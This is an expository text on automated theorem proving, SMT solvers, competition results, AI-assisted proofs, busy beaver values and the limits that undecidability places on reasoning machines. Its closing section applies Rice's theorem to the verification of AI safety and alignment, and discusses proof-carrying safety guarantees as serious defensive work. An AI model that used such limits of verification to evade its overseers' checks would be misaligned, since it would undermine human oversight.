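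The first pair of clauses has the instances R(b,a) and ¬R(b,a), which contradict each other, so the pair has no model and the original sentence is a theorem. The second pair contains no constant, so we add one, c. The terms are c, f(c), g(c), f(f(c)) and so on. A program that tests more and more instances never finds a contradiction and never halts.

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published the *resolution* rule, which avoids guessing instances. From A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ D, it derives C ∨ D, because A cannot be both true and false. If the two literals do not match exactly apart from the negation, the prover looks for the most general substitution that makes them match, a step called *unification*. For example, it matches R(x,a) with R(b,y) by replacing x with b and y with a. Resolving the clauses R(x,a) and ¬R(b,y) therefore leaves the *empty clause*, which is a contradiction.

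In the second pair, matching R(x,f(x)) with R(g(y),y) would require x = g(y) and f(g(y)) = y. No finite term can contain itself, as y would have to here, so no substitution works and there is nothing to derive. The prover stops immediately, and we know that the converse sentence is not a theorem.

Resolution can also take far fewer steps than checking structures. We showed earlier that no transitive relation leads from x to y to z and back to x without relating something to itself. A program that checks structures has to try 530 structures to establish this. For resolution, the clauses are R(a,b), R(b,c), R(c,a), ¬R(x,x) and ¬R(x,y) ∨ ¬R(y,z) ∨ R(x,z). Resolution derives ¬R(b,z) ∨ R(a,z), then R(a,c), ¬R(c,z) ∨ R(a,z), R(a,a) and finally the empty clause.

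Resolution is *refutation-complete*, meaning it can derive the empty clause from every set of clauses that has no model. It can't derive every consequence, however. For example, it never derives P(a) ∨ Q(a) from P(a). But if we add the negation of that formula, ¬P(a) and ¬Q(a), it derives the empty clause in one step. Robinson's rule also has to merge literals within a clause. Otherwise it could not refute P(x) ∨ P(y) together with ¬P(x) ∨ ¬P(y), since every clause it derived from them would again have two literals.

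*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computer-assisted mathematics, explains that this gives a semi-decision procedure for validity but not a decision procedure.

### Saturation

Provers such as E and Vampire apply resolution and similar rules in a loop. *Quantum automated theorem proving* (Sun, Ye and Deng, 2026) describes two ways the loop can end. If the prover derives the empty clause, the original formula is a theorem. If it can derive nothing new, the set of clauses is *saturated*, and the formula is not a theorem as long as the rules are refutation-complete. The loop may also never end.

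A prover that always used its newest clause might follow one endless line of reasoning and never reach the contradiction, so provers usually pick short clauses but regularly take the oldest unused one as well. They also delete redundant clauses. Once a prover has P(x), for example, it can delete P(f(a)), which is a special case.

Provers need separate rules for equality. The main one in modern provers is *superposition*, which replaces a term with an equal one. For example, the equation x + 0 = x lets the prover turn P(a + 0) into P(a) and delete the longer clause. The prover applies the equation in a preferred direction, because otherwise it could also turn P(a) into P(a + 0), P((a + 0) + 0) and so on.

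Preferred directions can also stop a search that would otherwise be endless. Suppose we know P(a) and that P(x) implies P(f(x)), and we try to prove the unrelated statement Q(a). The clauses are:

P(a)  ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x))  ¬Q(a)

Plain resolution derives P(f(a)), then P(f(f(a))), P(f(f(f(a)))) and so on forever. None of this helps to prove Q(a).

*Ordered resolution* ranks the literals and resolves only on the greatest literal in each clause. In the second clause this is P(f(x)), because f(x) contains x. To resolve on it, the prover needs another clause whose greatest literal is a negated P, and there is none. It cannot use ¬P(x), because that is the smaller literal in its clause. The set is therefore saturated, so the prover stops at once and shows that Q(a) does not follow.

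Ordered resolution skips many steps but is still refutation-complete, because every saturated set that does not contain the empty clause has a model. We can construct this model by going through all instances of the set's clauses from smallest to largest. Whenever an instance is false so far and its greatest literal is not negated, we make that literal true. In the example, this makes P(a), P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on true and leaves Q(a) false.

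The construction could fail only at an instance whose greatest literal is a negated statement ¬A, where an earlier instance made A true. Resolving these two instances gives a smaller instance that is also false. Since the set is saturated, it already contains a clause with this smaller instance, so the construction must have failed earlier. There is therefore no first failure, and hence no failure at all. (An instance that contains its greatest literal twice needs the merging rule.)

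No ordering can make every search terminate, because a refutation-complete method that always stopped would decide first-order logic. Provers also use strategies that are faster but not refutation-complete. If one of these stops without finding a refutation, we don't learn whether the formula is a theorem.

### SMT solvers

Programs that check software often have to reason about whole numbers, arrays and functions at the same time. We could describe all of these with first-order axioms, but several have efficient decision procedures. *Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) is the problem of determining whether a formula is satisfiable when symbols such as + and < have their usual meanings. *Call for papers SMT 2026* (Barbosa, 2026) lists program verification and test generation among the uses of SMT.

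An SMT solver first treats each atomic formula as a basic statement and uses a propositional solver to look for a satisfying row of the truth table. Separate procedures then check whether the literals in that row can be true together. If they cannot, the solver adds a clause that excludes the combination and looks for another row.

Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen showed in 1979 how to combine procedures for different theories. Suppose the literals are:

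x ≤ y  y ≤ x  P(f(x) − f(y))  ¬P(0)

The arithmetic procedure has no rules for f, and the procedure for functions and predicates has none for ≤. But the arithmetic procedure can derive x = y and pass it to the other, which then derives f(x) = f(y). From this the arithmetic procedure derives f(x) − f(y) = 0. The other procedure now has both P(0) and ¬P(0), so the literals are contradictory.

Exchanging equations is not always enough. If x is an integer with 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and f(x) differs from both f(1) and f(2), the arithmetic part implies that x = 1 or x = 2 but does not imply either equation alone. The solver therefore has to consider both cases. For formulas without quantifiers, the combination is a decision procedure if the theories share no symbols except equality and meet mild conditions.

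The guarantee disappears when formulas contain quantifiers. Solvers usually handle "for all" by trying instances built from terms that already occur. Suppose that ∀x (f(x) > x) and f(f(3)) < 5 hold in the integers. Since f(3) and f(f(3)) occur, the solver can try 3 and f(3) for x. This gives f(3) > 3 and f(f(3)) > f(3), so f(f(3)) is at least 5, a contradiction. If the solver finds no contradiction, some other instance might still produce one, so it may answer "unknown" unless it can show that all the conditions have a model.

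Quantifiers and free function symbols together can even rule out semi-decision. Consider these two conditions on a function m of integers:

∀x (m(x,0) = 0)  ∀x ∀y (m(x,y + 1) = m(x,y) + x)

Only multiplication satisfies both. A solver that eventually confirmed every valid formula of this kind would therefore confirm every true sentence about addition and multiplication, which no program can do. In pure first-order logic, by contrast, every valid formula has a proof.

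A solver may also return "unknown" only because of its method or time limit. According to the records of SMT-LIB, a library of test problems, the solver CVC3 returned "unknown" after 20 minutes on one problem in the 2010 competition. The solver Z3 found the same problem satisfiable in one second, and an older version of CVC3 had done so in about six minutes the year before.

### Competition results

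The main annual competition for first-order provers is CASC, in which a program must settle each problem without human help. On 27 July 2026, Vampire won every division for the second year in a row, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). SMT solvers have their own annual competition, SMT-COMP. The table gives results for 2025. Its CASC figures come from TPTP, which also maintains the library of test problems. SMT-COMP (2025) allowed 20 minutes per problem in its quantified divisions.

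| Competition | Kind of problem | Decidable in general? | Winner | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASC | First-order theorems | No | Vampire | 455 of 500 (91%) |
| CASC | Theorems about equations | No | Vampire | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| CASC | First-order non-theorems | No | Vampire | 110 of 150 (73%) |
| CASC | Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment | Yes | Vampire | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| SMT-COMP | Equality, no quantifiers | Yes | Yices2 | 3,821 of 3,821 (100%) |
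| SMT-COMP | Equality and linear arithmetic, no quantifiers | Yes | SMTInterpol | 1,798 of 1,936 (93%) |
| SMT-COMP | Numbers with a fixed count of binary digits, with quantifiers | Yes | cvc5 | 952 of 1,040 (92%) |
| SMT-COMP | Integers with addition, with quantifiers | Yes | Z3-alpha | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| SMT-COMP | Equality and free functions, with quantifiers | No | cvc5 | 1,714 of 4,426 (39%) |

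The shares in different rows are not directly comparable, because each competition chooses its problems differently. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, explains that CASC normally selects problems that some but not all existing systems can solve. Vampire's score of 91% therefore does not mean that it can prove 91% of all theorems people might give it.

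Even for integers with addition, where a decision procedure exists, no solver settled more than 78% of the problems within the time limit. But many problems from undecidable theories are easy. Vampire averaged less than seven seconds on the first-order theorems it proved in 2025. In 2026 the limit was 180 seconds per problem (TPTP, 2026). Longer limits might not help much, since Sutcliffe notes that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly.

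Vampire and similar programs are large and can contain errors. Before the CASC competition, the organisers test for errors by giving non-theorems to systems that look for proofs and theorems to systems that look for countermodels. Winning also depends on printing an acceptable proof or model. For a non-theorem, a saturated set of clauses can count as a model, even if every actual model is infinite.

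Checking answers can slow a prover down. In the 2026 competition for propositional solvers, a program from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) solved 300 problems in the parallel track, against 282 for the runner-up. A variant that checked its proofs while running performed significantly worse.

### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started the *Equational Theories Project* to determine which simple laws of algebra imply which others. The laws concern a single operation ∗ on pairs of objects, with no other conditions. The project covered all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times in total, up to renaming variables and similar trivial changes. These include the commutative law x ∗ y = y ∗ x and the associative law x ∗ (y ∗ z) = (x ∗ y) ∗ z. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications from one law to a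 different one.

The commutative law does not imply the associative law. One countermodel has the objects 0 and 1, with x ∗ y equal to 0 if x and y are both 1, and equal to 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but it is not associative, because (1 ∗ 1) ∗ 0 is 1 and 1 ∗ (1 ∗ 0) is 0. The law x ∗ y = z ∗ w does imply the commutative law, because substituting y for z and x for w gives x ∗ y = y ∗ x.

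No program can decide all implications between laws of this kind, but this list is finite, and the project settled every implication on it. The participants combined automated proofs with constructions that people devised for difficult cases, and Lean checked the results.

Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, later measured how much of this Vampire could do alone. Vampire attempted every implication separately, without using earlier answers. It alternated between looking for finite countermodels and running the saturation loop, first briefly and then for up to ten minutes. The results were:

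| | Number of implications |
|---|---|
| Proved | 8,173,585 |
| Refuted by a finite countermodel | 13,853,481 |
| Refuted by saturation | 814 |
| Not settled | 1,062 |

Vampire proved every implication that holds. It left 1,062 unsettled, about one in 20,700, and all of them are false. So at most 1,062 implications needed human ideas, and possibly far fewer, since other programs might settle some of them and one countermodel can refute many implications at once.

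Some of the false implications hold in every finite structure, so a search for finite countermodels can never refute them. A saturated set of clauses can, which makes refutation by saturation especially useful. Janota shows that short runs settled nearly all the implications, with only 19,818 left after the first two attempts.

The participants also asked which implications hold for all finite structures. When the project ended in 2025, they still did not know whether every finite structure that satisfies x = y ∗ (x ∗ ((y ∗ x) ∗ y)) also satisfies x = ((x ∗ x) ∗ x) ∗ x. This was the only question left open, apart from its mirror image with the order of ∗ reversed. Some infinite structures satisfy the first law but not the second.

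### Language models and proof checkers

Resolution provers work best when a short chain of small steps leads from the axioms to the goal, but much of mathematics needs new definitions and intermediate results. Mathematicians can write such proofs in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a program that checks every step. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool selects known results that might help with the current step, gives them to automated provers such as Vampire and E, and tries to rebuild any proof they find within Isabelle. The 2025 CASC included 1,000 problems from Sledgehammer, and no prover solved more than 441 of them.

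Since about 2020, researchers have also used language models to propose steps or whole proofs. To prove that 0 + x = x for every natural number x, for example, a model might propose induction. Lean then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, one for 0 and one for the successor of x, and the model proposes a step for each. If a step is invalid, Lean rejects it and the model can try another. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof, so an accepted proof can be trusted even if the model is unreliable.

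Checking a proof in Lean also involves an undecidable problem. Lean treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same expression, without a separate proof step, because both evaluate to 4. To check a proof, the kernel must often determine whether two expressions are the same in this way. Mario Carneiro showed in a 2019 thesis that no program can always do so. Lean lets some functions call themselves repeatedly if there is a proof that the calls must end. Under a false assumption, we can prove this for a function that simulates any given machine step by step. Whether two particular expressions count as the same then depends on whether the machine halts.

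The kernel instead uses a simpler test that never accepts different expressions as equal but sometimes misses equal ones. It may therefore reject a correct proof, or run out of time or memory while checking it. This rarely causes difficulty in practice, and an author can usually help by writing out an intermediate step. Proofs are still checkable in principle despite the undecidability, because a proof can include every step of the evaluation.

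A checked proof establishes a formal statement, given Lean's axioms and the definitions used. Jiang and colleagues stress that this statement may differ from the question people meant to ask. If someone mistranslates a conjecture, the kernel may accept a correct proof of a much easier statement. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original, as Szeider did for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

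### The record in 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and its geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Experts first translated the problems into formal language. By 2026 such systems were solving research problems.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. One solution constructs non-sofic groups, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory. An internal model found the arguments and then formalised each in Lean. The programmer and writer Simon Willison pointed out on 1 August that OpenAI had not published the number of problems on which the model failed (Willison 2026), so the model's success rate cannot be calculated.

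For the release on 6 October, which included the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, there is such a number. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Of these 372:

- 63%, or about 234, are complete solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. Another 27% settle special cases.
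- About 156, the 42% mentioned earlier, came with a complete Lean proof.
- 78 are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements by other means.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000, though some results needed much more.

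In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran a smaller test with ten problems, each known to have a solution of at most 12 pages. Five systems each had 24 hours and no human help. The best, ProofCouncil, which repeatedly uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven and cost $36, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil. A system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

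In this test, 30 experts graded the answers, rather than a proof checker. Wrong answers lost points, so a system scored better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. Declining to answer was therefore a permitted result, like an SMT solver's "unknown".

### What an unsolved problem tells us

Every problem in the First Proof test had a short solution, so a missing answer showed a limit of the system. For the roughly 3,600 problems without a result in OpenAI's October release, we can't determine from three hours without success why the model found no answer. Some may have proofs that it would have found with more time, others may need ideas beyond its reach, and some may be independent of the usual axioms.

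A prover's failure to find a proof can still be evidence that none exists, if we know how the prover performs on similar problems. Vampire proved every true implication in the Equational Theories Project, so every implication it failed to prove was false. We know this only because people and other programs settled the cases Vampire left open. The pattern need not hold for longer laws, since no computable function of a law's length limits how long the shortest proofs can be.

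Even an enormous search may leave a general question unanswered. An elliptic curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate its rational points, apart from finitely many. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that amateur and professional mathematicians had used AI to help search about 10¹⁹ curves for high ranks. They found three with a rank of at least 32. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding a curve of rank 33 would break the record but would not settle this, and neither would failing to find one.

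## What undecidability rules out for a reasoning machine

First-order logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can meet all three of these conditions:

- It halts with a yes or no on every formula it accepts.
- It is never wrong.
- It accepts every formula.

Any two of the conditions can hold together. The same is true for every other undecidable system, and for people if human reasoning follows an algorithm.

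### Giving up one of the three

A search through all proofs can be run on any formula and never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever if the formula is not a theorem. With a time limit, it answers "unknown" when the time runs out. The Busy Beaver Challenge (2025), a project to determine which small Turing machines halt, uses programs that answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". No single program has to settle every machine, because the next one can try those left undecided.

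Presburger's and Tarski's procedures always halt with the right answer, but only for one theory each.

A program can also answer yes or no for every formula if it is sometimes wrong. For example, it could search for a proof for an hour and answer no if it finds none. Its yes answers are then reliable, but some of its no answers are wrong. Language models that write proofs in ordinary prose also make mistakes. A proof checker rejects most of these faulty proofs, leaving the question unanswered, but it does not help if the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in their paper.

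For any program D that answers yes or no to whether each formula of first-order logic is valid, we can construct a formula that D gets wrong. Let M be a machine that writes out a formula that is valid exactly when M halts, then runs D on that formula. M can do this because a program can produce its own text by a standard technique. If D answers yes, M loops forever, and if D answers no, M halts, so D is wrong in both cases. We could correct D's answer to this formula, but the corrected program would be wrong about another formula constructed in the same way.

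If D is never wrong but may answer "unknown", we let M loop forever on that answer too. As with the halting problem, D must then answer "unknown". We know that the formula is not valid, but only because we assumed that D is never wrong.

### Proposed escapes

**Randomness.** Suppose a program tosses coins and, on each formula, gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program can then decide the same formulas by simulating it on every possible sequence of one toss, then two, then three and so on, until more than half of the sequences of some length lead to the same answer. That answer is right, because the wrong answer has probability at most 1/3. Randomness may help if we accept some wrong answers. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies several versions of the task of approximately solving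 the halting problem. A randomised algorithm can solve some of them with positive probability, but not others.

**Parallel machines.** One computer can do the work of a thousand by simulating each for one step in turn, so a thousand computers are faster but can't decide anything new. Infinitely many computers could decide whether a program halts, because the first could check whether it halts after one step, the second after two steps, and so on. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) mentions a similar thought experiment in which a computer falling into a black hole completes its nth step in 2⁻ⁿ seconds, finishing infinitely many steps in one second. Nesterov doubts that anybody believes such a computation is physically feasible.

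A trained neural network is a program that performs many matrix multiplications and other simple operations. Nesterov points out that nobody can explain from the matrices how such a network beats a grandmaster at chess. But the diagonal argument doesn't depend on how a program works, so it applies even to algorithms that nobody understands. Further training can change which formulas a network fails on. A network that keeps learning is still a program when combined with its training method, and at any time it has received only a finite amount of outside data.

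**New axioms.** Turing discussed the possibility of adding new axioms in letters to Max Newman around 1940. Newman had written that formal logic was about finding proofs that a machine can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing replied that if Newman meant one fixed machine, we would have to accept that we can never solve some problems. He added that we can also imagine different machines that allow different sets of proofs, and that with a suitable choice of machine, provability approximates truth better than it would with another.

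Turing was right that we need not stop at any one formal system. For example, we can prove more truths if we extend Peano arithmetic with an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if a program chooses all the new axioms, another program can list everything that ever becomes provable. By Craig's theorem, all these theorems follow from a single set of axioms that a program can recognise, so if the theorems are consistent, they are still incomplete.

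If no program chooses the axioms, this argument does not apply, but we need some other reason to trust each new axiom. In 1939 Turing studied what happens when we repeatedly add an axiom saying that the system so far is consistent, continuing even after infinitely many additions. He proved that if every number passes a given mechanical test, some sequence of these additions leads to a proof that they all do. However, finding the right sequence is as hard as finding out whether every number passes.

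### The Busy Beaver function

The undecidability of a general problem does not show that any particular case of it is hard. The *Busy Beaver function*, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, makes this distinction between the general problem and its particular cases precise. Its value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, when it starts on a tape of 0s.

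No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any machine with n states halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts. The same difficulty arises if we sort programs by length instead of by number of states. All the programs of a given length that ever halt do so by some definite time, but *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* notes that this time is not computable.

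Yet each value of S is just a number, and mathematicians have proved the first five:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(n) | 1 | 6 | 21 | 107 | 47,176,870 |

In 1963 Radó called the four-state case of the Busy Beaver problem "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof for it twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the following year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved that it is in 2024.

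A machine with five states has ten instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction either halts or specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so each has 1 + 2 × 2 × 5 = 21 possibilities. That makes 21¹⁰ machines, or about 17 trillion. The collaboration reduced them to 181,385,789 by filling in an instruction only when a machine first reaches it and by counting machines that differ only trivially as one.

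The halting machines were easy, because a computer can run 47 million steps almost instantly. To prove that a machine never halts, most of the collaboration's programs look for a set of configurations (each consisting of a tape, a state and a position on the tape) that includes the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and is one the machine can never leave. For example, suppose that in state A a machine replaces a 0 with a 1, moves right and stays in state A. If it starts in state A on a tape of 0s, we can use the set of all configurations in which it is in state A with only 0s at its current position and to the right.

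These programs settled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq (now called Rocq), the proof assistant that checked the whole result. Most of the contributors had no academic position, and some were anonymous. In July 2026, *TMBR* (2026), the monthly newsletter of the project's BusyBeaverWiki, reported that the proof had also been translated into Lean, largely with Anthropic's model Claude.

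The value for six states is unknown and enormous. If A is a tower of eight 10's and B is a tower of A 10's, then S(6) is greater than a tower of B 10's. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding the value requires solving a number problem that resembles the unsolved Collatz conjecture. Start with 8 and keep multiplying by 3/2, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

A machine called *Antihydra* halts exactly if this sequence at some point has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers continue to appear about equally often, the machine never halts, but nobody has proved that they do. At the end of September 2026, 797 six-state machines remained unresolved, not counting equivalent ones, down from 964 three weeks earlier. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the progress to AI.

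### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

If ZFC is consistent, some machines run forever although ZFC cannot prove that they do. One example is a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example of such a machine small enough for its states to be counted. It has 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record for the fewest states was 432, and in October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, partly with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine now has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October, and it has a proof in Rocq.

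Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(215). If it proved that the value is some number v, it could also prove that the machine is still running after v steps, and hence that it never halts. Any consistent system with recognisable axioms that can carry out this kind of reasoning can prove the value of S(n) for only finitely many n.

The smallest busy beaver value that ZFC cannot prove is between S(6) and S(215). Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC first fails at 20 states or fewer. Five years later, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he suggested that it might fail with as few as seven, eight or nine.

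Some famous problems can also be restated as whether a small machine halts. A certain machine with 25 states halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia published a machine with 120 states that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. This hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the primes are distributed. It was proved two months later, so Shunia's machine runs forever.

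### Halting for almost all programs

An undecidable problem can still be solvable in almost every case. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved this for the halting problem in one common model of Turing machines. They gave a fast algorithm that settles a proportion of machines approaching 100% as the number of states grows.

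In this model the tape has a left end, and a machine that tries to move past it falls off and stops, which does not count as halting. The algorithm runs a machine until it halts, falls off or returns to a state it has already been in. For a machine with n states, this takes at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off, the algorithm reports whether it halted. If a state repeats first, the algorithm answers "unknown".

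"Unknown" is rare because almost all machines with a large enough number of states fall off the left end of the tape before repeating a state. If a random machine has very many states, its first thousand steps probably all lead to new ones. Nothing has yet determined what the machine does in a new state, so it is equally likely to move left or right. Its position therefore changes like a random walk, and a random walk that starts at the left end eventually falls off with probability 1.

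The result thus depends on a trivial feature of the model, since a tape that is infinite in both directions has no end for the head to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence "unsatisfactory". With any kind of tape, about 13.5% of large machines contain no instruction to halt, so they obviously never do. When Bienvenu and colleagues wrote in 2015, it was still unknown whether some algorithm can decide halting for almost all machines with a two-way tape.

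The same problem arises in programming languages. Almost every random string of characters contains a syntax error, so if such strings count as programs that stop at once, halting is easy to decide for almost all programs in that language. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore consider languages into which programs from any other language can be translated with at most a fixed number of extra symbols. This keeps meaningless programs from making up almost all programs. In these languages, the proportion of programs up to a given length that halt does not approach any limit as the length grows, whereas in Hamkins and Miasnikov's model it approaches zero.

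Even if a result held for every model, we could infer little from it about mathematics, because mathematicians don't choose their questions at random. For example, a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is not typical of machines with 25 states.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books in 1989 and 1994. In outline, it is:

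1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can prove. These statements are the theorems of an axiomatizable theory T.
2. T is consistent.
3. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and so prove that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

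Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* T is consistent, then G is true, and T can prove this conditional too. To prove G itself, the mathematician also has to prove that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove its own consistency, so the mathematician, who by assumption can prove exactly what T proves, can't prove it either.

Lucas replied that we have to regard ourselves as consistent, because everything follows from a contradiction and we don't believe everything. But people can hold contradictory beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them. Penrose relied instead on what mathematicians regard as beyond doubt after careful reflection. This standard is not reliable enough, since Gottlob Frege took the axioms of his system to be laws of logic until Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they lead to a contradiction. Even if careful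 mathematicians are consistent, the argument works only if they prove it.

Mathematicians might also be unable to recognise T. If somebody gave a mathematician a program with billions of instructions that listed exactly the theorems they could prove, the mathematician might have no way to tell that it did so, or whether its output was consistent.

Gödel cautiously concluded in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that the mind can never solve. Undecidability does not prove that the mind is a machine.

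### Undecidability and automated mathematics

In July 2026 Jutla and Sharma argued that pure deduction is not enough to discover mathematics, because some problems are undecidable and many decidable ones require an enormous amount of computation. In their view, people get around both obstacles by recognising patterns, above all patterns in nature. Their main example is the idea that almost any function is a sum of sine waves. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this for vibrating strings in the 18th century because a string sounds several tones at once. Leading mathematicians rejected the idea, and Joseph Fourier revived it to describe heat flow long before anyone could justify it rigorously.

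Jutla and Sharma consider the objection that computers now prove theorems by deduction. They reply that proof assistants only check steps, while people supply the definitions and the overall plan. They describe AI systems such as AlphaProof as stores of patterns learned from human mathematics. They expect current language models to recombine known concepts well but struggle to introduce new ones.

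The historical account may be right, but undecidability does not support the contrast between deduction and recognising patterns. A program that recognises patterns is still a program, so it cannot decide first-order logic either, and no one claims that people can. The amount of computation deduction requires is a better argument, but it counts only against blind search, which no successful prover uses.

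Later results show how much mathematics is possible within these limits. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown reports that six proof checkers accept it, although no human has read it and nobody can explain why it works. Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every statement, so it gave no reason to expect such a proof to be out of reach.

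These results don't refute the claim that AI systems are stores of patterns. Novaknown reports that 14 of the 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems that Terence Tao had tracked were already in earlier papers. Human researchers also still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Until somebody understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to judge whether it contains new concepts.

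### Rice's theorem and the safety of AI

Some researchers have applied undecidability to the question of whether AI systems are safe, using a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if a property depends only on what function a program computes, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no program can decide which ones do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose programs that never halt lack the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any machine M, we write a new program that runs M and then, if M halts, does what Q does. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so a procedure that decided the property would solve the halting problem. If programs that never halt have the property, we choose a Q that lacks it.

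The same construction works for harmful actions. Suppose a program is safe if it never deletes a certain file. A program that runs M in isolation and then deletes the file is safe exactly when M runs forever. We can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it deletes the file, so by Post's theorem no program can list all the safe ones. Any set of rules that certifies only safe programs therefore leaves some safe programs uncertified, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states.

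Undecidability does not prevent us from building programs that we can prove to be safe. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI model. They conclude that designers should guarantee the required behaviour, including always halting, through a model's architecture instead of verifying it afterwards. Designers could also supply a proof of safety with each program, and users could refuse to run any program without one. A simple checker can verify such proofs. It would reject some safe programs, but the designer can often rewrite a rejected program so that it is easier to prove safe.

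Many AI models fall outside Rice's theorem because they accept only inputs of limited length and always stop. In principle, we could test such a model on every input. But a model that reads 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, so in practice we would need a proof that it is safe. Finding one for a network with billions of learned weights is very difficult, and so is defining "safe" precisely enough for a proof, but neither difficulty follows from undecidability.
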